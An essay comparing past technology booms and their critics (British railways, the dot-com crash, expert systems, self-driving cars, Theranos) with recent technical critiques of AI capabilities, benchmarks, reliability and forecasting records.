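British trains kept running after railway shares crashed in the late 1840s, and people went on shopping online after internet shares crashed in 2000. So for each boom, the question of who was right needs separate answers on capability, timing, revenue and price.

### British railways

Britain had 2,240 miles of railway in 1844. By the end of 1847 Parliament had approved about 9,400 more, though companies never built all of them. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that private investors put about £44 million into construction in 1847, nearly as much as the national budget. As a share of the economy, that was equivalent to over $1 trillion in the United States in 2010. Charles Darwin, Charles Babbage and the Brontë sisters all owned railway shares.

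Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were in effect counting on £60 million by 1850 or 1852, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that the new lines cost too much and earned too little, and that fraud, which many people blamed, only hid the problem for a while. Promoters had promised that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% of its cost, before running expenses. Most new lines cost 50 to 100% more than that and brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or between 2.5% and 5% of their cost.

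The boom had powerful critics, including *The Times*, but nearly all of them worried about the strain of building so many railways at once. The few who doubted that the finished lines would be profitable mostly gave no figures. Odlyzko shows that they could have estimated the revenue with simple arithmetic. In the 1830s, forecasters had successfully predicted a railway's passenger traffic by doubling the number of people who already travelled the route by stagecoach. Tax records implied that coach passengers in England travelled a total of about 358 million miles a year. Doubling that, at 2 pence a mile, gives about £6 million a year in fares. Freight would have added roughly £3 million, bringing the total to £9 million. The official forecasts for the new lines implied at least £24 million, probably because rival lines were counting the same travellers.

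Revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million. So a careful sceptic would have been right to sell the shares, but would have underestimated revenue by more than a third, because the method assumed that the economy wouldn't grow.

The enthusiasts were right about how big the railways would become. They expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles of track by about 1850, and the network did reach 24,000 miles, but not until the early 1920s. Annual revenue was £109.4 million by 1905, whereas people had been ruined by expecting £60 million half a century earlier.

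Investors also had a reason to ignore the critics. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Richard Cort wrote pamphlets in those years claiming that directors were faking their profits. He kept quiet through the boom of the 1840s, then announced in 1849 that events had proved him right. Another pamphleteer, Arthur Smith, had revived the claim in 1848, just as shares were falling. Smith was also wrong, since the main lines kept paying dividends, though smaller ones, but readers who sold because they believed him would have done well.

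### The internet and fibre-optic cable

The Nasdaq index rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then fell to 1,185 by September 2002. The fall wiped out $4.4 trillion, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. After inflation, the index didn't recover until 2018.

One company that failed was the online toy shop eToys. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, which had once sold as much in a day as eToys sold in all of 1999. The chief executive of eToys said it was losing money on purpose to build its brand. It closed in March 2001.

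Investors who bought eToys shares because they expected the internet to hurt toy shops were roughly right about the technology but wrong about which company would benefit. Toys "R" Us collapsed in 2018, and Goldfarb and Kirsch say the usual explanation is competition from Walmart and Amazon. Even Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001 before recovering.

Telecoms companies made a simpler mistake. They spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States, partly because executives at WorldCom, a large network operator that went bankrupt in 2002, kept saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three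 years. They thought the internet was growing very fast, but not fast enough to fill the cables.

Critics who doubted the internet itself did much worse. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. Even people who understand a technology unusually well can misjudge how it will make money. Sergey Brin and Larry Page argued in a 1998 research paper that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users, but they went on to make Google one of the most profitable companies in the world by selling advertisements.

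### Early AI and its critics

AI's own history is a better test of technical critics, because governments paid for most of the early research and share prices mattered little. For the charity funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see what people had predicted.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so it took four times as long as Simon predicted. He also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the full range of problems that people do, but he gave no date.

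In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported that nobody had managed to translate general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It was right on both points. The government cancelled its funding for machine translation, and good free translation took about another half-century. The committee's statement was only about the near future, and a reader who took it to mean that computers would never translate well would have been wrong.

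*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, contains mathematical proofs, which is about as strong as a technical critique can get. A perceptron is a simple neural network. With two inputs x and y, each either 0 or 1, its most basic form answers "yes" when

ax + by > t

where training sets the numbers a, b and t. Suppose it should answer "yes" only when exactly one input is 1. It must then satisfy

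a > t, b > t, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t

The first two conditions imply that a + b is more than 2t. Since t isn't negative, a + b must also be more than t, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore can't satisfy all the conditions at once.

A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a third outputs "yes" if the first fires and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but they guessed that studying them would be "sterile". In the 1980s researchers popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers, and today's language models have dozens. Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer networks was correct, but their unproven guess about what later research would discover was wrong.

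The guess also affected the outcome. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after the book came out. Slow progress is weaker evidence for a critique if funders stopped paying for the research because of it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field of AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak, but came to think that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument only covered computers programmed in the style of the time. It didn't cover neural networks, which also run on digital computers.

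James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reported to his government in 1973 that AI programs worked on small, tidy problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities exploded. That was a fair description, and the government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In a televised debate that year, Lighthill also called the general-purpose robot a mirage, a claim that his evidence about existing programs couldn't support.

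The best of the early sceptics may have been Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components did a job together and no single component had an easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well. Two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two. He could be right about both because he never assumed that all machines would share the limits of existing ones.

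Muehlhauser guesses that, at the time, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went. But John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, doubted the optimists without hindsight. In 1961 he argued with Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field. When they told him what computers would eventually do, he asked how long he would have to wait, and he came away unconvinced.

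The optimists hadn't persuaded all their colleagues either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such machine existed by the end of 2022, so the last group was right and more than half of the specialists were too optimistic.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

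Private investment in AI began in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Many companies also bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language that most AI researchers used. Demand began to collapse in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for less money. Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

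Several of AI's founders had been sceptical. Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* in 1984 that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. That same year, a panel of senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to disaster, and coined the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow. The sceptics were right that customers would be disappointed, but the Lisp machine makers lost out mainly to cheaper hardware.

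Investors in the 1980s AI boom were mostly betting that narrow business software would sell. Muehlhauser found little sign that they believed promises of human-level AI, although people often cite the period as an example of this. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI turned up only three from 1971 to 1992. The boom is therefore evidence about investors' revenue claims, but it provides little evidence about how well anyone can predict AGI.

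In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. In response, American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored some of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Like investments by funds that copy one another, these responses added no independent evidence that the Japanese plan would work. The project cost about $400 million and ended in 1992 without producing the computers it had promised.

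### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021.

Investors and technical critics were both wrong about self-driving cars. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran a headline in 2022 declaring that self-driving cars were going nowhere even after $100 billion.

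By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had been giving the public driverless rides in the Phoenix area for two years. In February 2026 it was selling more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Tesla's system for private owners still required a driver to supervise it.

Critics also misjudged timing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and well-known sceptic of AI timelines, predicted on 1 January 2018 that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, though its cars can ask remote staff for advice, so a strict judge might give Brooks some credit. Brooks did better than Musk for the first few years, but his prediction proved too pessimistic by about eight years.

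Nobody yet knows whether the money was well spent. If the average fare is $20, Waymo's 400,000 rides a week bring in about $416 million a year, and the valuation was roughly 300 times that. Like the railway investors, Waymo's backers could be right about the technology and still have paid too much.

### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It raised more than $700 million, and in 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. In October 2015 the reporter John Carreyrou revealed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the company did most of its tests on machines bought from other manufacturers. It shut down in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

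Specialists had been suspicious of Theranos for years. Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told Elizabeth Holmes, its founder, at the start that her first idea for a device wouldn't work. In early 2015 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis pointed out that the company had published almost nothing in medical journals. Most of the money came from wealthy families, including the Waltons and Rupert Murdoch, while most venture firms that specialised in medical technology didn't invest.

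Venture firms turn down nearly everything they see, so one specialist's refusal would be weak evidence against a company, but refusal by nearly all specialists is stronger evidence. Suppose a sound medical company of that size would attract at least one leading specialist fund 90% of the time, and an unsound one 40% of the time. The unsound company would then be six times as likely as the sound one to have no such investor (60% against 10%).

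AI companies' claims are easier to check than those of Theranos, to which they are sometimes compared. The biggest investors in AI have their own researchers, and customers can test a language model themselves, which Theranos made very hard to do with its machines. The comparison works better for secretive startups whose backers know nothing about the field, such as the ones fergusq described.

### The records of futurists

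Anyone can in principle grade people who predict technology for a living, but the grades vary widely. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects AI to transform human life within decades, claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. He counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two.

An article repeating the 86% claim cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu, a software engineer, graded that list and got 7%. Neither figure is conclusive, because Kurzweil graded himself and Luu was a single critic grading a different list. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong reached results between the two. They judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 to be true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 to be plainly false.

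Luu is more convincing on why Kurzweil went wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would be growing by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had exaggerated the trend and assumed that it would speed up.

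The other futurists on Wikipedia's list scored no higher than 10% on predictions that were clear enough to grade. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. His record is impressive, but it doesn't show that he could predict when something surprising will happen, because a forecaster who always bets against change will have an excellent record until the year a major change happens.

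Luu also praises forecasters who knew one field deeply, such as Microsoft's early leaders. However, Luu chose those examples from memory after everyone on the original list had done badly, and people tend to remember experts who turned out to be right.

### Do technologies follow a hype cycle?

The research firm Gartner has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. In this model, a breakthrough attracts attention, and expectations climb to a peak and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". People then work out what the technology is good for, and its use rises gradually to a plateau. If AI follows the cycle, a crash would be a stage on the way to success.

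The evidence for such a regular pattern is poor. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved through the stages even roughly as predicted. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

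Together, those two figures imply that about half of technologies never enter the trough (if the fifth of all technologies that recover are 40% of those that enter it, half must enter it). So a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI is due for a slump, or that it would recover from one. The six-in-ten figure probably doesn't apply directly to AI, because many technologies in such lists never had large numbers of paying customers.

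### Which innovations produce bubbles?

Most books about bubbles cover only bubbles, which makes it impossible to tell what causes them. Goldfarb and Kirsch avoided this by studying 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated heavily in them. They found booms and busts in radio and, to a lesser degree, television and the telephone, but none in insulin, although it saved the lives of diabetic children.

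They identify four things that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows which companies or business models will make money from the innovation.
- Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- There is a good story about where it is heading.
- Many of the people buying are new to investing.

Electric lighting is the clearest example. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and rich local businessmen who knew him funded his company. They mostly kept their shares, and there was no bubble. In London, where small investors could easily trade on credit, a bubble in companies selling the same system grew and burst in 1882. Both cities had the same lamps, so the bubble can't have been a sign of whether they worked.

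The early telephone business is a similar example. In 1879 Bell's company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months, after its rival Western Union agreed to stay out of the telephone business, some of the shares sold for $600. In that time investors had learned which company would profit from telephones, but little about what telephones could do.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then tested their four factors on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. This is a good safeguard against fitting a theory to the past. But their definition of a bubble is somewhat circular, because they count a boom and bust as one only if it came with a story and an influx of novices, two of the factors meant to explain bubbles. They also admit that some technologies had the right conditions and produced no bubble.

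Pástor and Veronesi offer a rival explanation, in which prices rise and fall without anyone being foolish. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* tests this theory on early American railroads and finds that share prices fit it. Odlyzko thinks British investors made an avoidable mistake that simple arithmetic would have exposed. Both explanations could be true, since they concern different countries. But a sceptic who believes Odlyzko should look for a calculation that nobody has done, while Pástor and Veronesi's theory implies that there is none to find.

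In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of 8 on the scale he and Kirsch use to rate the risk of a bubble. Aviation and radio also scored highly, and both technologies worked, so the score is a reason to worry about AI share prices but not to doubt the technology.

### The limits of arguing from history

People sometimes remember failed booms better than successful ones. Odlyzko says historians seldom mention the railway mania of the 1830s, which paid off, while the disastrous one of the 1840s is famous. Suppose half of all hyped technologies succeed, and people later remember 90% of the failures as hyped but only 30% of the successes. Three-quarters of the technologies they remember as hyped will be failures, so a sceptic who relies on memory will put the odds against the next one at three to one when they are even.

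Successes also stop counting as hype, because they become ordinary. McCarthy is said to have complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. This has happened to chess programs, spam filters and software that reads handwriting.

Records of failed AI forecasts can also be unreliable. Minsky said that a *Life* reporter made up the 1970 quotation, often repeated by critics of AI, in which he predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found so many other errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", that the quotation deserves little trust. He also examined a widely used collection of 65 AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people who had answered the same blogger's questions. The collection is therefore weaker evidence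 than 65 independent opinions would be.

Goldfarb and Kirsch chose innovations that historians already considered important, so their sample can help predict bubbles but can't show how often an exciting technology turns out to be useless.

The number of cases is also small. Critics were right about price in perhaps four of the five commercial booms described here, with self-driving cars still undecided. For someone who began with no idea how often critics are right about price, four out of five would leave a 95% range from about 36% to 96%. That calculation treats the cases as a random sample, but most of them are famous because investors lost money. Even thirty properly chosen cases, with critics right in half, would leave a range from about a third to two-thirds.

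| Boom | What it could do | When | Who earned money | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Investors right | Investors decades too early | £15 million in 1852, against £60 million expected | Critics right: shares fell 64% |
| Internet and telecoms, 1990s | Investors right | Investors too early; Krugman too dismissive | Often not the companies people had backed | Critics right: Nasdaq fell 77% |
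| Expert systems, 1980s | Both partly right: useful for narrow jobs | Critics right to expect disappointment | Some users saved millions; Lisp machine makers failed | Critics right about Lisp machines |
| Self-driving cars, since 2015 | Critics right at first | Musk and Ford too early; Brooks too late | Argo and Cruise failed; Waymo is growing | Undecided |
| Theranos, 2003–2018 | Specialists right | The promised device never arrived | Investors lost their money | Specialists right: $9 billion to nothing |

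## How well do technical critiques predict what AI will do?

Critics' claims about today's language models are easier to check than Minsky and Papert's were, because companies release new models every few months and anyone can test the new ones on the same questions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold a machine-learning company to Uber, is the best-known of these critics. He has argued for decades that neural networks need to be supplemented with rule-based methods, and he has published lists of AI failures, claims about architecture, and forecasts about the AI business.

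### Tasks that a model fails

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continued any text that a user typed. Marcus gave it some very easy sentences to complete. When he wrote that two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he wrote that there was one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, his January 2020 essay for The Gradient, praised GPT-2's fluent prose but concluded that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

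GPT-3 came out a few months later and avoided many of these mistakes. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published a new list, based on about 150 prompts. They said they had designed the prompts to be hard and had thrown out any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly, so the prompts weren't "either a representative or a systematic sample of anything". The list showed that GPT-3 made silly mistakes, but not how often it made them.

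In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which Gary Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds at it, and the critics find something slightly less trivial that the bigger model fails at. Alexander retried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four clearly right.

Marcus reports in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that Davis found a flaw in this test. Alexander had retried only the questions that the older version got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the newer version failed any that the older one got right. When Davis ran the whole list, he found a smaller improvement and some new errors. The flaw matters because these models give different answers to the same question on different attempts. A model with a 50% chance of getting each such question right would have about a one-in-three chance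 of getting at least four of its six failures right on a second attempt, even if it hadn't improved.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the questions Alexander had quoted. A model with an even chance on each question would do that about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's published examples. Rewording two or three of the questions made no difference, but that is too few to settle whether they were right.

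By early 2025 Marcus was criticising mistakes that another model on sale did not make. He asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states, and it left some out. A subscriber paying $20 a month gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), and got a table with all 50 states.

Marcus can reasonably reply that he never claimed those particular sentences would defeat every later model. In 2022 he argued that the general weaknesses remained, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered nine months. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, writing that even a model that avoided all the listed blunders wouldn't thereby be approaching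 AGI.

They are right about the logic, since a student who has learned the answers to last year's exam may not understand the subject. But the reply makes the critique very hard to refute. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting GPT-4, and almost anyone would have expected them to, because every imperfect system fails at something. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander asked why improvements should stop before human level when each model had been better than the last.

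One reader of the GPT-4 results suggested a fairer test. If some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that models fail year after year.

### Scores that overstate ability

Before using a benchmark that way, a forecaster has to know whether it measures what it seems to. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model passes a problem if its code passes the project's automated tests.

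OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. It also examined the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A good programmer who had never seen the answers might struggle to score much above 84%, and a model that scored higher could owe part of its score to memory. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

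Code can also pass the tests without being what people want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of some of these projects to review AI solutions that had passed. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the solutions.

METR is better known for its graph of *time horizons*. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take those people before a model's success rate drops to 50%. The estimate rose about 200-fold in three years, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

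Marcus and Davis objected in 2025 that 50% is an arbitrary pass mark and that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. For example, a person takes several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand and a second to see that a friend is upset, but the multiplication is far easier for a computer. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in 12 hours.

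In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. It also says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The correction makes little difference to a 200-fold rise. The objection about which tasks METR chose is more serious, because rapid progress on one set of tasks can't show that AI is improving as fast on another.

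People can reject the graph and still think AI is improving. Dan Luu, the software engineer who graded Kurzweil's predictions, calls METR's benchmark meaningless and prefers to rely on general impressions. But in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he also describes using AI to write a complete regular-expression engine (software that searches text for patterns) with minutes of his own time. He thinks building the engine and modifying a search tool to use it would once have cost millions of dollars.

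Measurement critiques predict that a model will do worse on real work than on tests, and that prediction has held up well. These critiques don't predict how well the next model will do on either.

### Claims about architecture

Marcus has long warned about the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. He said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and later told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

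Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, has given a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it makes a mistake on each token with probability e, and can never recover from one. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a 10,000-token answer would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. But the result depends on the assumption that mistakes are permanent. If the system notices and repairs a fraction c of them, the chance becomes

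(1 − e(1 − c))^n

and with c at 99% the same answer is right about 90% of the time. The formula is correct, but the forecast depends on whether anyone can teach models to check their work.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that take many steps to solve. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so adding discs makes it harder. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. They also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles than on easier ones, and telling them the method hardly helped.

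Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had penalised models for things that weren't failures of reasoning. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which is more than the models had room to write out. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution at all, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models did well. (He had started the reply as a joke, and it contained mistakes of its own.)

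Marcus sided with Apple and pointed out that the models were already failing at about eight discs. An eight-disc puzzle takes only 255 moves, which the models had plenty of room to write, so Lawsen's first objection can't explain every failure.

A small, steady error rate might explain more of the failures. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. The error rate would still be a weakness, because a simple program from the 1960s could solve the puzzle perfectly.

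Engineers can overcome a limit on one model by building a system from many. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked several copies of a small language model for each move and let them vote. The researchers supplied the method, so the result doesn't show that a model could have planned it alone.

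LeCun hasn't changed his mind about language models. In September 2026 he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. His company is developing world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. Investors have funded his company as well as companies that build language models.

LeCun's broad claim could still be right, but a narrower version has already proved wrong. In a January 2022 interview, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. People know that the object will move too, but LeCun thought no text explained this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even "GPT-5000". Within about a year, ChatGPT could correctly say what would happen to the object.

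### Tests designed to stay hard

In 2018, Marcus cited François Chollet as another expert who expected progress to stall. Chollet created the ARC tests, one of the best-known attempts at a lasting benchmark, which measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, the system plays small games, all of which people can solve, and has to work out the rules without instructions.

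When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two results, 37 points apart, came from running the model with different software. For the first, the foundation used its standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model. For the second, it let the model use OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model had seen and done so far. Comparisons over time should use the first figure, but the second also matters for judging what AI systems can do, because customers will use the tools too. Given the size of the gap, critics who test a bare model should be cautious about drawing conclusions about the finished product.

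Mathematicians wrote Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, to be about as difficult as research. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, then declared Tier 4 saturated.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The original set had 50 problems, while a version that Epoch released in June 2026, after correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, had 43. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, though it's hard to see how corrections or access could explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%.

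The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and neither benchmark tests the kind of continual learning that fergusq thought was missing. But anyone who took "deep learning is hitting a wall" as a forecast in 2022 would not have expected results like these.

Marcus says he made a narrower claim, that training on ever more data wouldn't by itself cure hallucinations (confident false statements) or fix reasoning. That claim has held up much better. AI companies turned to new kinds of training for reasoning, and they now let models run programs and look things up. Some of Marcus's critics argue that AI agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software, are the sort of hybrid he wanted. As with Dreyfus in the 1960s, the criticism of one method was largely sound, but it was a mistake to assume that the industry would stick to that method.

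### Reliability and cost

Marcus and Davis's complaint about METR's 50% pass mark leads to a different kind of critique, that a model may be able to do a task and still fail too often to be useful. METR also publishes 80% time horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

METR assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Its curve can be written as

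p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. For the two Opus 4.5 figures to fit, k must be about 0.58. The same curve then gives the task length for any success rate:

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The 99% figure is especially doubtful, because a few badly designed tasks could account for a 1% failure rate. Still, the rows show how a model that looks impressive on a graph can be frustrating to use at work.

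Better models reduce this problem too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes in about 14 months, or 3.4 doublings. Reaching 99% on tasks of that length would take about 45 months, if the trend and the shape of the curve both lasted. So for someone who believes the trend, a reliability critique is a reason to expect a delay, and how long depends on how reliable the system has to be.

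Whether an unreliable system is worth paying for depends on how easily people can check its work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and the AI gets it right half the time. The worker saves 25 minutes on average if checking takes 5 minutes (half of 60, minus 5), but loses 10 if it takes 40. Programmers can often check code by running it, and Luu noted in 2024 that making a model try again until the tests passed gave fairly good results. This helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could grow so fast while its models still made mistakes.

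Marcus drew the wrong commercial conclusion from a correct technical one. Writing in Communications of the ACM when OpenAI was valued at $29 billion, he saw no reason to expect anyone to solve hallucinations soon, and said that if they didn't, "the bubble could easily burst". Nobody has fully solved hallucinations, yet by late 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation more than 40 times as high. He could still be right about a crash, but investors who sold in 2023 because of hallucinations would have missed a very large rise.

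The argument about cost has also weakened, at least for Anthropic, whose operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was about 4% of its revenue, though its spending commitments still carry considerable risk.

### How Marcus scores himself

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He says that AGI didn't arrive that year, GPT-5 was underwhelming and still hallucinated, and agents weren't reliable.

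A score of 94% means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Someone who made 17 predictions that were each 95% likely would expect to get about 16 right. Marcus deserves most credit where other people disagreed with him, as Elon Musk did about whether AGI would arrive in 2025. He also deserves some credit for GPT-5. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had in effect sold it as AGI, and that it was "not the quantum leap that a lot of people were led to expect". But whether GPT-5 was "underwhelming" is a matter of opinion. METR's 50% horizon for it was about 3.5 hours, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4.

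His seven forecasts for 2024, on which he gave himself full marks, show how much depends on the grader. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about reasoning and AI, graded them again at Marcus's request:

| Marcus's forecast for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 |
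| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.25 out of 7 |

Marcus called this extremely uncharitable. His main complaint was about the second forecast, since many people had expected GPT-5 and it didn't appear in 2024. Habryka replied that OpenAI had introduced reasoning models that year, which he considered a massive advance. Both readings of the forecast are defensible. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the forecast might have failed even on Marcus's reading.

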